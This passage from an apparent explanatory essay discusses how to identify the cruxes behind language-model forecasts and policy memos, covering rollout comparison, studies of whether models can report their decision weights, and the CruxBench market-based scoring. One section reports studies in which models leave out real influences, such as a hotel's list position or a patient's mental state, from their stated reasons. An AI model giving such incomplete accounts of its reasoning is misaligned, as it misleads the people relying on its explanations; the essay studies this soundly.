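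The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Using a different model to extract the cruxes shrank the basketball gap by 11 points, and asking GPT-5.4 for a second list changed the Metaculus gap by about ten. The researchers checked their matching method against 2,000 pairs that another model had judged, but only three of the matching pairs joined a crux named in advance to one from the rollouts, so they couldn't measure how accurate the method was on the pairs that determine the overlap.

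The thorough method is inexpensive. At list prices, and excluding the forecasts themselves, asking in advance cost about 1.2 cents per game, reading one rollout cost about 0.1 cents, and making the 36 comparisons cost 6 to 8 cents. Matching the cruxes for the main evaluation took 6.4 hours on a graphics processor, while using a language model as judge would have taken an estimated 550 hours. At the same price per comparison, comparing 30 rollouts of the memo would cost less than a dollar.

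A bigger problem for the official is the length of the list. In a demonstration, 30 forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 about the price of using AI models produced 86 distinct cruxes. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally and leave weighting them to future work. The official could use the rollouts to rank the cruxes roughly. Suppose 20 of 30 rollouts assume that the agency has enough staff, and 18 of those recommend the rule, while only 3 of the other 10 do. By the formula for the value of information, learning which assumption a rollout made gives about 0.27 bits of information about its recommendation. A fact that rollouts disagree on but that is unrelated to their recommendations would give almost none. This measures only correlation, so the official would still have to resample the reasoning to find out whether the assumption changed the recommendation.

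### Assumptions that every rollout shares

Comparing rollouts cannot reveal an assumption they all share. Reber and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, noting that if the model always had the same belief about Frontier's cash, that belief would not be a crux. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a model's forecasts differ, but it is a serious limitation in an audit, because a conclusion may depend most heavily on an assumption that appears in every rollout.

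More rollouts help only if the model sometimes questions the assumption. If one rollout in 20 questions it, nine rollouts have a 37% chance of including at least one that does, and thirty have a 79% chance. If only one in 500 questions it, thirty rollouts have a 6% chance. An error that the model learned in training could appear in every rollout. The official might then conclude that the point was settled because the rollouts agreed, but rollouts from the same model aren't independent opinions.

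Reading a single rollout can reveal some of these assumptions. The instructions for that method are to list the premises that would change the forecast if they were false, whether or not another rollout disputes them. If every rollout includes the claim that developers will comply because the fines are large, reading any one of them could show that the forecast depends on C, but comparing them would not. The study's scoring counts such a premise as a mismatch, so it probably understates how useful single rollouts are to someone who wants to know what a conclusion depends on.

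None of the three methods is likely to find the memo's missing premise about cost. The instructions call for objective facts about the world, and whether a fall of a fifth is worth the cost is partly a value judgment, so it could be left off the list even if the rollouts split evenly on it. Mapping the memo is a better way to find the premise. Comparing rollouts from different companies' models might also reveal an assumption that only one of them makes, though models trained on similar text may make many of the same assumptions.

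### Can models report how much each factor counts?

Other researchers ask models how much weight they give to each factor in a decision, which is easier to check than a list of cruxes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each decision involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, with random weights that the training examples never stated. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from 50 new choices per character, and separately asked the model to report them.

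The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions of the models without the instilled preferences could hardly guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

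A model can learn to make decisions well before it can describe them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at different stages of training. At an early stage, the choices of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models made equally good choices but never learned to report them accurately.

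An accurate report also doesn't show that the model observed its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on choices may have taught it to describe them as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguish such stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens. This matters to an official asking about one particular memo, because a model might correctly report that it usually gives compliance a lot of weight even if the minister's wording led it to ignore compliance this time.

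Models are worse at naming the one factor that decided a particular choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni had four small models, each with and without extra reasoning, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software. The policies, for example, differed in effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to 400 decisions of each kind, and it correctly predicted 80% of new choices. The attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one the statistical model identified 61% of the time overall and 70% for policies.

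Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes, but when the statistical model and the language model disagreed, the statistical model was usually more accurate. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute it had identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the language model had named.

Models can also omit an influence from their stated reasons. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to pick one of five invented hotels and randomly varied each hotel's price, guest rating and other features. The models' stated reasons ranked the features roughly in order of their actual effects, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But models favoured hotels at the top of the list, an advantage worth about $12 a night on average, without naming position as a reason. They also cited the hotel's brand more often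 than its tiny effect justified. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which the patient's mental state on arrival affected a Claude model's decisions more than anything else did, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

These studies measure what a model responds to, but a crux also has to be an open question. If all five hotels have the same guest rating, the rating can't be a reason to choose one over another, however much weight the model gives it.

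Still, the correlations in these studies look better than the lists of cruxes did. One likely reason is that the researchers gave the model a short list of factors and asked how much each counted, whereas Reber and colleagues asked it to think of the cruxes itself. The official could try the easier task by giving the model the premises from the argument map and asking how the recommendation would change if each were false. Nobody seems to have tested this on policy memos, but the official can check the answers by requesting new memos with one premise changed at a time.

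### The cruxes of the question itself

All these results concern what drives a model's conclusions. An official who wants to know whether repeat incidents will fall needs the cruxes of that question, which may differ from the model's. For example, free throws might well decide a basketball game even if all the rollouts agree about them. The rollouts might also disagree about how many turnovers a team forced last week, which anyone can look up.

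*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find cruxes in this second sense. It used 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Eight models read the same news articles, and for each event, each model proposed one yes-or-no question that should have an answer within a window of up to 30 days. Another model then searched the news for each answer and when it became known.

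The score depends on how far the market moved. If *p* is the average price in the 24 hours before the answer and *p*′ the average in the 24 hours after, the score in bits is:

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)]

For example, a rise from 24% to 43% scores about 0.125 bits. A crux's value of information also depends on how the market would have reacted to the opposite answer, which nobody observes, so the score for one crux does not measure it. But the average score over many questions estimates the value of a model's cruxes in general. The average fall in entropy estimates the same quantity, and Dai and colleagues report both.

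| Model | Main score (bits) | Average fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| The best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.199 |

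Only the top three models did significantly better than a random moment on the main score, and none did on the other score, the fall in entropy. The main score correlated at 0.90 with a general index of model capability, so newer models may do better. But that correlation is based on only eight models, and the two scores rank them quite differently, with GPT-3.5 Turbo last on one and fourth on the other. Dai and colleagues prefer the main score because it is usually less noisy and because the fall in entropy penalizes useful news that makes the market less certain.

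Some evidence suggests that the better cruxes are useful. When the researchers gave three other models a crux from Claude Opus 4.6 together with its answer, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from each of the eight models reduced the error to some extent.

Small differences in wording can change the score a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market jumped, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Llama 3.1 8B's crux was whether police would recover a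 jewel by 15 November. A recovery would have been far more informative to traders than an arrest, but none was recovered by then and the crux scored 0.0002 bits.

The market's movement measures how much traders changed their minds around the time a crux question was answered, so it can't separate the effect of the answer from that of other news on the same day. On 12 November 2025, the pop group NewJeans announced its return after a contract dispute, and the market on whether it would perform again that year rose sharply. Llama 3.3 70B's question, which was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans, scored 0.502 bits, the same as GPT-5.4's question about formal talks to restart the group's activities.

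In 64% of cases, the answer was no because nothing had happened by the deadline, which often moves a market very little. The answers also had little relation to the final outcomes. They were yes for 32% of the events that happened and 30% of those that didn't. This comparison is harsh, because a yes to a good crux can make the event less likely. For example, a yes to "Will the group appeal against the court ruling?" would presumably have made a performance less likely.

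The official can't score the memo's cruxes this way, because there is no betting market on whether repeat incidents will fall by a fifth. Even if there were, a score in bits could mislead the minister. News that raised B from 60% to 80% would score 0.132 bits without changing the decision, while news that lowered B from 52% to 48% would reverse the decision but score less than 0.005 bits.
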